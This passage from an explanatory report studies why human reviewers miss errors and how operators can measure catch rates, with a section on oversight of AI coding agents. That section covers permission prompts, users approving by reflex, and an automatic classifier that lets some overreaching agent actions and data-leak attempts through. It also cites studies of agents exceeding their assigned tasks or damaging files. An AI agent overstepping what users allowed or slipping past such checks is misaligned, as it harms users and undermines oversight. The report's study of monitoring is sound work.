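When targets become rare, people sometimes do the opposite and begin to see them where they would not have before. Levari and colleagues reported this in 2018 and called it prevalence-induced concept change. Lyu and colleagues describe the main experiment, in which people judged, without feedback, whether dots ranging from blue to purple were blue. As blue dots gradually became rarer, people began to call more of the in-between dots blue. In similar experiments, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening when threatening faces became rare, and more borderline research proposals to be unethical when unethical ones became rare.

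The criterion falls in these cases, so false alarms increase but misses do not, possibly because someone who keeps answering "no" without feedback cannot tell whether targets are rare or they are missing them. If they suspect they are missing targets, they will answer "yes" more readily.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, produced both effects with the same task, a search for a T among Ls in which the T appeared in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets and searched for less time when targets were rare. The 98 who received no feedback had more false alarms when targets were rare, but no reliable change in misses. These results come from a conference abstract, so they are less certain than results from a full paper.

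Other studies without feedback found almost no change in the criterion. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, the average criterion was 0.34 at high prevalence and 0.31 at low prevalence, a difference that could be due to chance. The table summarises the pattern that Lyu and colleagues see across the research.

| What people know about how rare targets are | How clear the standard is | Usual reaction when targets become rare |
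|---|---|---|
| They get feedback after every answer | Clear or vague | Stricter, with more misses |
| They get no feedback but know that targets are rare | Varies | Stricter, with more misses |
| They have neither | Vague, such as whether a dot is blue | Looser, with more false alarms |
| They have neither | Somewhat clearer, such as whether two photographs show the same person | Looser in some studies, no change in others |

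In Cox's letter search, people raised more false alarms without feedback even though a T is easy to define. The clarity of the standard may therefore matter less than the table implies.

The pattern suggests that experienced staff who check payments for fraud will need more evidence to flag a payment as fraud becomes rarer, because they know how seldom it occurs. New staff who judge whether comments are hostile have a vaguer standard and less idea of how many hostile comments to expect, so they may start to reject remarks that they would have approved in a week with more hostile comments. Lowering the threshold for flagging would then produce more false alarms than the original rates predict.

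The rejection rate is a rough sign of which reaction is occurring. For the invented reviewer with a d' of 2 and a criterion of 0, lower prevalence alone would reduce the rate from 33% in the queue of 200 to 19% in the queue of 2,000. A rate well below 19% in the larger queue suggests that the reviewer has become stricter about what counts as an error, and a rate still near 33% suggests that the reviewer has become looser. The comparison works only if the operator has a good estimate of prevalence in both queues.

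### Text, code and documents

Almost all the evidence on the prevalence effect comes from images. Caruso and colleagues combined publications that used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. The letter tasks involve spotting a shape rather than reading.

The experiment closest to document checking is *You shall not pass*, a study of fake IDs in which people decided whether two pictures showed the same face. The researchers varied the share of mismatched faces and the amount of feedback. People missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, and the results suggested that their criterion had changed. The task is a realistic test of an ID check, but it involves comparing faces, whereas checking an invoice or a contract involves comparing facts and numbers.

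The closest example for written text is the set of research proposals in Levari and colleagues' work, where judgements moved in the opposite direction. One would expect this from the table, since people disagree about what is unethical and the participants had no feedback. The result is weak evidence about checking text against a clear standard, such as whether a translation leaves out a sentence.

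None of these experiments involved reviewing code, contracts or invoices. But the theory behind the criterion does not depend on images, and Caruso and colleagues mention early monitoring experiments in which how often sounds occurred also affected only the criterion. Rare errors therefore probably make reviewers' criterion stricter with documents too, though by an unknown amount. Early quitting probably depends more on the material, since a reviewer can stop halfway through a 40-page contract but has little to skip in a three-line code change.

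Records from ordinary work cannot easily show why reviewers approve more changes without comment. When this happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers may have had less time for each change or may have come to expect that the next one would be fine.

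## When the reviewer approves what a machine proposes

In many queues, reviewers check a machine's output, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a command proposed by an AI agent. They see the output before forming an opinion and can accept it with one click, while rejecting it often means giving a reason or working out a better answer. Reviewers may then miss errors even if they are rested, have enough time and see errors often.

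### Automation bias, habituation and tiredness

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, for example when a radiologist accepts the software's wrong diagnosis. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a tumour the radiologist overlooks because the software marked nothing.

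Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated prompt. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study may be an example, since they accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. They had got used to dismissing reminders, whereas a reviewer who usually says "yes" gets used to approving.

Tiredness builds up during any demanding work and eases with rest. Automation bias can affect even the first item of the morning. Habituation may return the next day if the prompts look the same. An operator who wants to know which one is causing missed errors can try three changes. A break should help most against tiredness, a prompt with a different look against habituation, and hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has given one against automation bias. However, reviewers also learn from a long run of harmless prompts that errors are rare, and this effect is hard to separate from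 habituation.

### How far wrong advice pulls people

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the best-known radiology experiment on how reviewers respond to machine suggestions, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 46%.

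Those figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that comparison for a simpler task, classifying samples of dark and light cells. On the kind of sample that the simulated AI got wrong, people who received its advice made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people who didn't. In the next phase, the error rates on these samples were still 15% to 24% for those who had received the advice, compared with 6% for the others.

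Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in 29. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but the resulting errors were larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the general public changed an initial identification to match wrong advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy.

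Having to commit to an answer first may partly explain the lower rates, but the rates measure different things. The 7% is a share of all 560 pathology assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it does not measure how often experts followed wrong advice.

Wrong advice doesn't always do measurable harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items for which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 of them wrong. Its help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it got right and by 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

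People also reject good advice. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) varied the AI's accuracy in a task where people had to detect deception. People were right 57% of the time with advice from a poor model and 76% of the time with advice from a model that was right 90% of the time. They would have done better by accepting everything the more accurate model said.

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from online workers with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their own work. Expertise does not fully protect against the bias, however, since Dratsch and colleagues found it in radiologists who were experts doing a familiar task.

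### Checking an AI's work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the largest recent experiment on how people review a machine's proposals, reported in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled the errors. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Four of the remaining seven were wrong for everyone.

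Whether the first three answers were good or bad made no detectable difference to how well people checked the other seven. Three answers seem to be too few to create or destroy trust, at least in this task. People working through a review queue see hundreds, and the experiment can't show how that many would affect their trust.

The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of figures with errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count. Catching those required workers to understand the rules as well as compare numbers.

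Beck and colleagues also made half of the workers type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers rejected fewer figures, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms, while their overall accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if they had a higher criterion for rejecting a figure. Workers who thought well of AI also missed more errors than sceptical ones. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75.

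*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to real code review. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two. In the other two, it passed the checks but was wrong (a silent defect). The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

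Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are sure is therefore a poor way to find missed errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly found that a new display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

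The order of the tasks also seemed to matter. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Perhaps a failure puts people on guard and a single success relaxes them. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and 9% is oddly low given that participants caught 39% of the defects that came before the visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues' result therefore needs to be repeated with more people.

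### Permission prompts and the 93% figure

AI coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code write files and run commands on a user's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the default settings at the time required the user's approval for every file write and shell command. This created a queue with a very low threshold for review, and the reviewer was usually someone who wanted to get on with the task.

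Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The company takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer also approves 93%. In general, with prevalence p, catch rate q and false-alarm rate f,

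approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − q)

An operator who knows only the approval rate has one equation with three unknowns. The table shows four invented reviewers who each reject 70 of 1,000 requests.

| Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 93% | 100% |
| 70 | 5 | 65 | 93% | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 61 | 93% | 90% |
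| 10 | 1 | 69 | 93% | 10% |

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference proves little about how carefully they review, because a careful user would also reject plans more often. A plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command to list some files, and a careful user can reject a harmless request simply because they want the agent to try something else.

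To tell careful approval from careless approval, an operator needs to know how users respond to dangerous requests. The most direct way to find out is to use seeded items. An expert can also examine a random sample of approved requests and count the dangerous ones. Or the operator can have someone else grade requests by risk, then check whether users reject risky ones much more often than routine ones. Response times help in extreme cases, because nobody can read a 40-line script in a second, but a quick approval of a familiar one-line command may be sound.

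### Dangerous commands in a test

In the most direct of these measurements, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but testers who had seen 50 prompts had also been working longer and had more reason to expect the next prompt to be harmless. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached 50 prompts soonest, some of the drop may reflect differences between testers.

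Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in the session, before they had much time to tire or get used to the prompts. So most of the misses must have another cause, which could include habits from earlier work with similar tools.

Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so we cannot calculate their sensitivity. If they rejected 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users reject prompts in general, d' would be about 0.8, compared with 2 for the invented reviewer in the first section. This is a rough guess because it combines rates from two groups of people.

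The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own code would probably do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Still, the test shows that reviewers with a high approval rate can be very poor at detecting problems, which the approval rate alone could not show.

Some prompts are almost impossible to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. The same paper analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or otherwise mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which users had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt did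 not show what the command would do. Closer attention to the prompt would not have helped much in those 31.

### How approval changes with experience

Many users eventually stop answering prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off. In effect, these users have raised the threshold themselves, even though the operator never decided that the extra requests were safe.

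Blockchain News reports from an Anthropic study that new users of an AI agent turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

The higher interruption rate could mean that experienced users watch the agent closely and step in when something looks wrong. It may instead reflect the change of settings, because users who have turned off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those who approve each action can stop it at the next prompt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reprinted by The Greek Courier, adds that part of the shift to automatic approval may come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste as they get to know the product.

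In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes in open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or they may trust the agents more because the agents have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, habituation, because approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, and because people who approved more also commented less. The evidence from comments is weak, because better code would also lead careful reviewers to approve more and comment less.

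Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient, but this decline also fits both explanations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Counting defects in the changes approved early and late would do more to settle the question than more approval data.

### Software that answers the prompts

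Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. Anthropic introduced it as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans in August. According to Anthropic, actions that only read or search go ahead at once, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can undo. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier.

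The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter on each action, tuned to block uncertain cases. If it flags an action, the same model evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so unlike a human reviewer, they cannot be swayed by a persuasive but wrong justification. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user gets approval prompts again.

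The table combines Anthropic's tests of the classifier from both articles, which may have used different versions of it.

| Actions tested | Number | Classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

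On its own, the fast filter would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous ones. The second stage removes nearly all of those false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions.

The 17% comes from the most realistic test, but with only 52 actions the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier might do worse on those. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

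In the tester study, the classifier blocked 800 commands that the human approved, and the human blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

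Anthropic says that someone who checks every action carefully would arguably be worse off with auto mode's classifier, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to infrastructure. Auto mode compares favourably with people who click through the prompts or have turned them off.

Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues used 205 people's choices about sharing personal data to build a model that predicts such choices with 85% accuracy. A model like this learns what people approve, which is not necessarily what is safe. It would also learn to repeat approvals that people gave because they were tired. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead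 of a real preference.

Automatic checks also leave people fewer prompts to answer, which might lead them to read the remaining ones more carefully. Yan (2026) ran a small test of this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* People without a software background supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group of 34 had to decide whether to approve each action. For another group of 44, a model approved 8 harmless actions and left the other 10 to the participants, including all 7 that went beyond the task.

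The people who answered all 18 prompts blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far, and those who answered 10 blocked 53.9%. The shorter queue showed no sign of improving the catch rate, even though 70% of its prompts deserved a "no", compared with 39% in the full queue. The simulated day took only a couple of minutes of people's attention, so they had little time to tire of the prompts. Some of the approvals may also have reflected real preferences. Of the 34 people who saw every prompt, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few would consider a serious mistake.

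A third group of 35 people set rules in advance for categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, and their block rate across all excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who answered every prompt.

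## Measuring the catch rate and the errors that escape

Researchers can report a catch rate because they know which items contain errors. Operators don't know this and can't learn it from ordinary review results. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for items that nobody reviewed. The review results would be the same whether every unreviewed item were sound or every one contained an error. Measuring the catch rate therefore requires extra work, and there are three established methods.

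### Sampling the items that nobody reviewed

Lawyers use a procedure called an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents it holds, and software often decides which ones a lawyer reads. The test takes a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over, as ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* explains. The share of relevant documents in the sample is an estimate of the share in the whole discarded pile. For a review queue, the equivalent pile is the automatically approved items:

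1. Fix the threshold and the sample size.
2. Pick items at random from those the system approved.
3. Have a careful reviewer check them.
4. Multiply the share that contain an error by the number of items the system approved.

In the invented stream, a queue of 1,000 leaves 9,000 items unreviewed, with 15 errors among them. The table shows what a reviewer would find in a sample of 300.

| Errors in the sample | How often this happens | Estimated errors among the 9,000 | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
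|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | about 90 |
| 1 | 31% | 30 | about 140 |
| 2 | 8% | 60 | about 190 |

The most likely result is that the sample contains no errors. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples like this can misleadingly suggest that nothing was missed. The upper confidence limit on the error rate is a better guide. When a sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. An operator who finds no errors needs a sample of 59 items to rule out an error rate above 5%, 299 to rule out one above 1% and 598 to rule out one above 0.5%.

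Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no sampling scheme can do much better without assumptions about where the errors are. But the operator can spread the sample over time. Checking 50 items a day for about six months gives a sample of 6,000, which would contain about 10 errors. If the error rate stayed steady, this would narrow the estimate to between 7 and 28 errors a day.

Many lawyers use a sample of 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this number to a margin of error of 2 percentage points. In the invented stream, 2 points would be 180 errors, 12 times the actual number. The actual margin is smaller when errors are rare, but Grossman and Cormack point out in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (2020) that nobody can calculate it until the sample has been checked.

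The operator can stratify the sample, dividing the items into groups by score and sampling each group separately. Suppose 150 of the 300 sampled items come from the 1,000 approved items with the highest scores, which contain 9 errors, and 150 come from the other 8,000, which contain 6. The chance of finding at least one error rises from 40% to 79%. The operator also gets a direct estimate of the error rate among the items that a lower threshold would add to the review queue.

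Stratifying this way makes the estimate of the total less precise. Each error found in the high-scoring group represents about 7 errors, but each one found in the low-scoring group represents about 53, so a single error there changes the estimate a lot. If the sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the total is about 220, compared with 90 for a simple random sample, because only 150 of the 8,000 low-scoring items are checked. A simple random sample is therefore better for setting an upper limit on the total, while stratifying is more useful when deciding whether to lower the threshold.

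If the operator changes the threshold because of what the sample contained, they need a fresh sample to judge the new threshold.

### Mistakes by the person who checks the sample

The calculations above assume that checkers make no mistakes. If they catch only 80% of errors, the estimate is a fifth too low on average, and the upper limit rises from 90 to about 112. Checkers may well do worse, because only 1 in 600 items in this sample contains an error, and people tend to miss errors this rare.

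False alarms can distort the estimate even more. If a checker wrongly reports an error in 1% of sound items, a sample of 300 will produce, on average, about 3 false reports and 0.5 real errors. The estimate would then average about 105 errors instead of 15. A second person should therefore confirm each error that the checker reports.

Grossman and Cormack's protocol for legal review deals with part of this problem by mixing samples from three piles. It takes 400 documents that the review identified as relevant, 400 that reviewers judged irrelevant and 1,600 that the software excluded. A lawyer then labels all 2,400 in random order without knowing which pile each came from. This prevents the lawyer from assuming that a document is irrelevant because the software excluded it, and relevant documents are less rare in the mixture.

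Errors also escape when reviewers approve them, so checking the approved items matters too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can make a review look more complete than it was. In a patent case described by the law firm Sidley, the elusion test covered both the documents that reviewers had rejected and those that the search terms had missed.

For a review queue, the three piles are the items reviewers rejected, the items reviewers approved and the items the system approved. Suppose reviewers of the 1,000 items catch 90% of errors and reject 5% of sound items. They approve about 878 items, 8 or 9 of which contain an error. An item that a reviewer approved is then almost six times as likely to contain an error as one that the system approved, so it takes fewer checks to find errors among reviewer-approved items. To estimate the catch rate,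 the operator divides the number of errors among rejected items by the number among all reviewed items.

A low error rate among automatically approved items is weak evidence that a queue works. In the invented stream, the rate is 0.17%, but even if the system approved everything, it would be only 1%. Grossman and Cormack recommend comparing the number of missed items with the number found.

They also suggest searching the discarded pile for types of document the software may have missed. An operator could do the same for a fraud technique absent from the risk model's training data. Such a search can find rare errors that a random sample would miss, but it can't provide an error rate.

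### Planting known errors

Another way to measure the catch rate is to put seeded items in the queue and count how many of them reviewers reject. The established example is threat image projection, which adds fictional weapons to x-ray images of bags at airports. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

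The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect errors that experts have confirmed, preferably real ones that escaped in the past.
2. Insert them at random times, in the same format as ordinary items.
3. Record whether each reviewer rejects them.
4. Remove the items afterwards, so that nobody pays a fictional invoice.

If reviewers reject 42 of 50 seeded items, the estimated catch rate is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 92%. An operator who also wants the false-alarm rate can add items known to be sound. The formulas in the first section can then be used to calculate d' and c from the two rates.

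Fifty items are too few to compare individual reviewers, especially if some reviewers get harder items than others. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining a large amount of data and allowing for the difficulty of each image, which depends on the threat, its angle and what else is in the bag.

Seeded items may be easier to catch than real errors, because the people who write them include only the kinds of error they can think of. An invoice with a total ten times too high tests whether reviewers notice large numbers, but not whether they would spot a supplier that doesn't exist. If the seeded items are easier, the catch rate measured with them will overstate the rate for real errors.

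Airports have tried to address this problem. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) sets out a planned experiment for the US aviation regulator that would compare how well screeners detect real and fictional threats. In the United Kingdom, the defence contractor QinetiQ checks the quality of new image libraries for the authorities, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Even so, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a University of Basel thesis, notes that little research had examined whether these measurements are reliable and valid.

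Other queues can run a simpler check. The operator collects real errors that escaped, removes any sign of how they were found, and sends them through the queue again. If reviewers catch 60% of these but 84% of the invented errors, the invented ones are probably too easy. However, the escaped errors are probably harder than average, since a reviewer or the risk model has already missed them once.

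Reviewers may also recognise seeded items. Suppose they recognise a quarter, perhaps because the same fictional supplier keeps appearing, and catch all of those. If they catch 70% of the rest, the measured rate is 77.5%. An operator can look for this by comparing how often reviewers catch an item when it first appears with how often they catch it later.

Finally, seeded items make errors more common, which can itself raise the catch rate. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, mention a field study where fictional threats appeared in 4% of bags, more often than real ones do. If reviewers checked all 10,000 items in the invented stream, seeding at this rate would raise prevalence from 1% to about 5%. With a d' of 2 and equal costs, the best criterion would then become less strict, and the catch rate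 would rise from 10% to 32%. The measurement would be correct for the queue with seeded items but three times too high for the same queue without them. (A later section covers seeding as a way to improve detection.)

The distortion is smaller when real errors are common or seeded items are few. Adding 20 seeded items to the queue of 1,000 raises prevalence only from 8.5% to 10.3%. The mammography experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, described in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), is a good model for queues with very rare errors. The researchers spread 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, over many months of normal work. Cancer remained rare, so the specialists' 30% miss rate is a fair estimate for ordinary screening of similar cases. With so few seeded items, however, the measurement takes a long time.

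### Two blind reviews of the same items

Capture-recapture estimates the catch rate without adding invented errors to the queue. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many animals in the next catch have marks. In a review queue, two people review the same items without seeing each other's decisions, and a third person confirms the errors they report.

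Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors and the other finds 36, with 30 found by both. The first reviewer has caught 30 of the second reviewer's 36 errors, or 83%. If this reviewer catches the same share of all errors, there must be 40 / 0.83 of them, or 48. In general,

estimated number of errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

The second reviewer caught 30 of the 40 errors the first reviewer found, a catch rate of 75%. Together they found 46 different errors, and the method implies that about 2 more escaped them both. Reviewing the whole queue twice takes a lot of work, but a random sample is enough if it contains a few dozen errors.

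The estimate assumes that an error missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other. Errors that are hard for both make the estimate too low. If the items also contain 12 errors that neither reviewer can see, the counts are still 40, 36 and 30, and the estimate is still 48. But there are now 60 errors, and the true catch rates are 67% and 60%.

The bias remains even when the hard errors are difficult, rather than impossible, to see. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reviewer finds 60 errors, and about 45 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of 80 errors and a catch rate of 75%, although the true rate is 60%.

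Reviewers who see the same machine suggestion, or who had the same training, are likely to miss the same errors, which makes the estimate of total errors too low. Their decisions will also overlap too much if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. Reviewers with different specialities can make the estimate too high. For example, if one is good at spotting wrong prices and the other at spotting missing signatures, they will find few of the same errors. Doing the calculation separately for each type of error helps, although it leaves fewer errors in each group.

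Legal researchers have used a related method to decide when a document review can stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many relevant documents reviewers haven't found yet. One version stops the review based on the best estimate, and a more cautious version uses the 95% confidence interval. Both worked well in simulations, but the researchers had to design a new sampling strategy because ordinary document review does not produce the kind of samples the method needs.

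### Disagreement about what counts as an error

All these methods depend on someone deciding which items contain errors, and competent people often disagree. Grossman and Cormack report that when two equally good teams review the same legal documents, each agrees with no more than about 70% of the other's "relevant" labels. So a team that misses nothing by its own standard may have an apparent catch rate of about 70% when another team checks its work.

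An operator should have someone read the disputed items before treating the other 30% as missed errors. If most involve a vague rule, a clearer rule will help more than closer attention, and adding staff or shortening shifts might have no effect.

How much reviewers disagree depends on the work. Two people will usually agree on whether an invoice matches an order, but may not agree on whether a comment is hostile. Even judgements that seem factual can produce disagreement. Wolfe notes that it is surprisingly hard to get radiologists to agree that a "normal" chest x-ray shows nothing suspicious.

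Grossman and Cormack suggest letting a panel of three decide by majority vote, though they say this is rare in practice. They also propose that two independent teams label the sample. One team's labels serve as the standard, and the other team, the control, shows how well a careful review does against it. If the control team catches 72% of errors by this standard and the queue's reviewers catch 70%, the reviewers are doing about as well as anyone could expect. If the control team catches 95%, the reviewers are missing many errors that a careful review would catch.

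Reporting clear errors and debatable ones separately is also useful. If reviewers have become stricter about debatable items, the overall catch rate can stay constant even while they catch a smaller share of the clear errors.

### Linking the catch rate to load

To find out whether volume affects the catch rate, an operator needs to know the conditions under which reviewers saw each test item. For each seeded item, the queue software should record:

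- who reviewed it and whether they rejected it
- how many items that person had to review that day
- the average time they spent per item that day
- how many items they had reviewed since their last break

The operator can then group the seeded items by each measure and plot each group's catch rate with its confidence interval. Grouping by combinations of measures is useful too. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Plotting performance against time alone would have mixed busy and quiet sessions and made the decline look smaller.

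The time per item should be the day's average, not the time spent on the seeded item. Reviewers quickly reject an error they spot at once and keep looking when they are unsure, so the shortest reviews could have the highest catch rate even if hurrying makes reviewers miss more errors.

Plots of catch rate against workload for ordinary work can mislead because busy days differ from quiet days in other ways. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones, however much work they have. On quiet days half of the errors are easy, so reviewers catch 75%. On busy days a crude scam floods the queue and 80% of the errors are easy, so reviewers catch 84%. A heavier load would then appear to improve detection. If the scam were sophisticated, a heavier load would appear to worsen it. Seeded items of constant difficulty remove this problem, but experienced reviewers may also be on holiday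 on the busy days.

Random assignment separates the effect of load from the effect of hard days. Each day, the operator randomly assigns some reviewers a normal load and others a heavy one, and fills both from the same pool of items, so a hard day affects both groups equally. Each reviewer should work under both loads, so that differences between people largely cancel out. Seeded items should make up the same share of both loads, or errors will be rarer in the heavy one.

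Because a larger queue can change several things at once, the operator has to choose which to vary.

| Possible cause of missed errors | Assign at random | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | Number of items per reviewer | Working hours, mix of items |
| Longer sessions | Time between breaks | Time per item, mix of items |
| Rarer errors | Share of low-scoring items in the queue | Number of items, working hours |

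A lower threshold sends reviewers more items and makes errors a smaller share of them, so a test that varies only the number of items will understate the harm. An operator can measure the total effect by randomly assigning reviewers to queues that use the old or new threshold, each with the workload that threshold would produce.

These experiments can take weeks. In the first section's example, a larger queue stopped fewer errors if the catch rate fell from 84% to below 76%. An operator needs about 390 seeded items under each load to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. At 20 seeded items a day across both loads, the experiment takes about eight weeks. It takes longer if a reviewer's results vary a lot from day to day, because items from the same day then add less information than items from different days.

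During the experiment, reviewers under the heavy load may miss more real errors. A second review of a random sample of their work catches some of these errors and shows whether the result for seeded items also holds for real ones.

### What routine records can show

Approval rates, review times and complaints cost almost nothing to collect. None of them gives a catch rate, but each can reveal certain problems.

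An approval rate sets a ceiling on the catch rate if the operator has a separate estimate of prevalence. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of items they reject, so

catch rate ≤ rejection rate / prevalence

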